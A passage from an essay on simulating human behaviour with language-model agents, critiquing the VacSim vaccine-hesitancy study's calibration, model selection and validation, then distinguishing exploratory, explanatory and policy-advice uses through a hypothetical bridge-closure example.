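In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to model the effects of public policy. Their system, VacSim, places 100 agents with American demographic profiles in a simulated pandemic. Each week, the agents read news, a vaccination policy and one another's posts, then write a post and rate their willingness to get vaccinated from 1 to 4. The researchers count ratings of 1 and 2 as hesitant. They tested cash payments, community ambassadors and vaccine mandates, each in a weak and a strong version.

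The design avoids some of the problems described above. Each prompt contains only the persona and five remembered lessons, so a long transcript can't weaken the persona's effect. The researchers also ran the simulation without a policy and measured each policy's effect against that run, which removes any drift that both runs share from the measured effect.

The starting level of hesitancy, however, is not a finding, because the researchers adjusted each model to bring the share of hesitant agents as close as they could to 45%, the figure from a survey of real Americans. Some models came very close, but Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini still missed it by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers had each agent give a probability for every rating, then applied a temperature setting to those probabilities. Suppose an agent gives the four ratings probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, and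 the first two ratings count as hesitant. The agent then has a 20% chance of being hesitant. At a temperature of 2, the chance rises to 33%, and at very high temperatures it approaches 50%, because all four ratings become almost equally likely. Making the answers more random can therefore move a group of mostly willing agents towards the survey figure. The researchers acknowledge that extreme temperatures made some models' answers less faithful to their personas.

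The researchers then checked whether strong policies reduced hesitancy more than weak ones, and dropped three models in which some policies increased hesitancy. This makes sense as a test of the software, but the remaining models can't provide independent evidence that strong policies work better. If a strict mandate made real people more resistant, a model that reproduced this might have failed the test.

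VacSim's best simulated curve, from Llama 3.1 8B, differed from real vaccine hesitancy by an average of 2.82 percentage points over 35 weeks. This seems to support the simulation's realism, but the researchers picked the curve from several after comparing them with the real data, and they did not compare it with a simple forecast such as a straight line. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so its training text probably covered the pandemic. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can do well on tests of past events because those events were in its training data.

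The other result is that Llama 3.1's ranking of the six policies resembled that of 18 experts. The measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of policies that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six policies make 15 pairs, and Llama's score of 0.733 means the rankings agreed on 13 of them. A match at least this strong would occur by chance with probability 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, although Hou and colleagues call it significant. Three of the pairs consist of a strong policy and its weak version, and the researchers had already selected models that tended to prefer the strong one. The experts also judged feasibility and acceptability as well as expected results, and nobody knows whether their ranking was right.

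The agents' explanations may also offer insight. Hou and colleagues identify distrust of institutions, insufficient incentives and conflicting information as barriers to vaccination. But they included explanations of vaccine hesitancy from the public health literature in the agents' prompts, so the agents may partly have repeated what they were told. They also instructed agents to be stubborn when necessary, because preliminary tests suggested that pro-vaccine messages persuaded the models too easily.

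| Possible claim from VacSim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Models respond differently to the same policies | Yes, for the models and prompts tested |
| Favourable news reduces stated hesitancy in these models | Yes, because it happened in all the models that reached this test |
| Distrust makes real people resist the policies | Only as an idea to test, since the prompts may have supplied it |
| Strong policies work better than weak ones | No, because the researchers selected models that showed this |
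| A particular policy would raise vaccination rates | No, because the agents only stated intentions |

Hou and colleagues present VacSim as an early exploration, not policy advice. The well-supported claims are mostly about language models and are useful to anyone building a better simulation.

### Exploring, explaining and advising

How much these failures matter depends on what the simulation is for. Ye and colleagues distinguish between exploring possibilities, explaining a mechanism and advising on policy, and ask for stronger evidence for each use than for the one before. Taillandier and colleagues make similar distinctions, and add that role-playing agents are already useful in serious games and training, where a believable conversation matters more than an accurate result.

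An agent used for exploration can be useful even if it is wrong. Suppose our nurse stops visiting her sister after the bridge closes because there is no bus home in the evening. The planner can ask real residents whether they would have the same problem, and a false lead wastes only a survey question. Taillandier and colleagues still want an exploratory pattern to persist under new random numbers, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and to be possible to disprove. Persona collapse particularly limits exploration because agents that respond alike will raise few unexpected problems. If they raise none, a planner shouldn't take that as evidence that the closure would cause none.

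An explanation needs a comparison that isolates the proposed cause. If conversations between neighbours made opposition grow, as the planner thinks, opposition should grow less when the software blocks those conversations, and the difference should hold across models and formats. For explanatory research, Taillandier and colleagues accept only hybrid simulations, in which explicit rules control the environment and the language model handles a limited part of the agents' decisions. They also want evidence that the language model explains more than a simpler rule would.

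A hybrid simulation can make weak agents look more reliable than they are. Taillandier and colleagues call this physics washing. A traffic simulation might calculate every journey time to the second, but if the language model is wrong about whether the nurse would drive after dark, modelling the roads and junctions precisely won't correct the error.

Policy advice usually requires knowing the size of an effect as well as its direction. The town needs to know how many cars will use the next bridge upstream. The exaggerated effects in Park and colleagues' study suggest that agents could get that number wrong by a large factor. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that current methods don't support precise forecasts from unconstrained language models.

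A planner could test such a forecast on other towns that are about to close a bridge, recording the predictions before the closures so that the results can't be in the model's training data. The simulation would have to predict the change in traffic better than a simple estimate from earlier closures, and in several towns, since one success could be luck.
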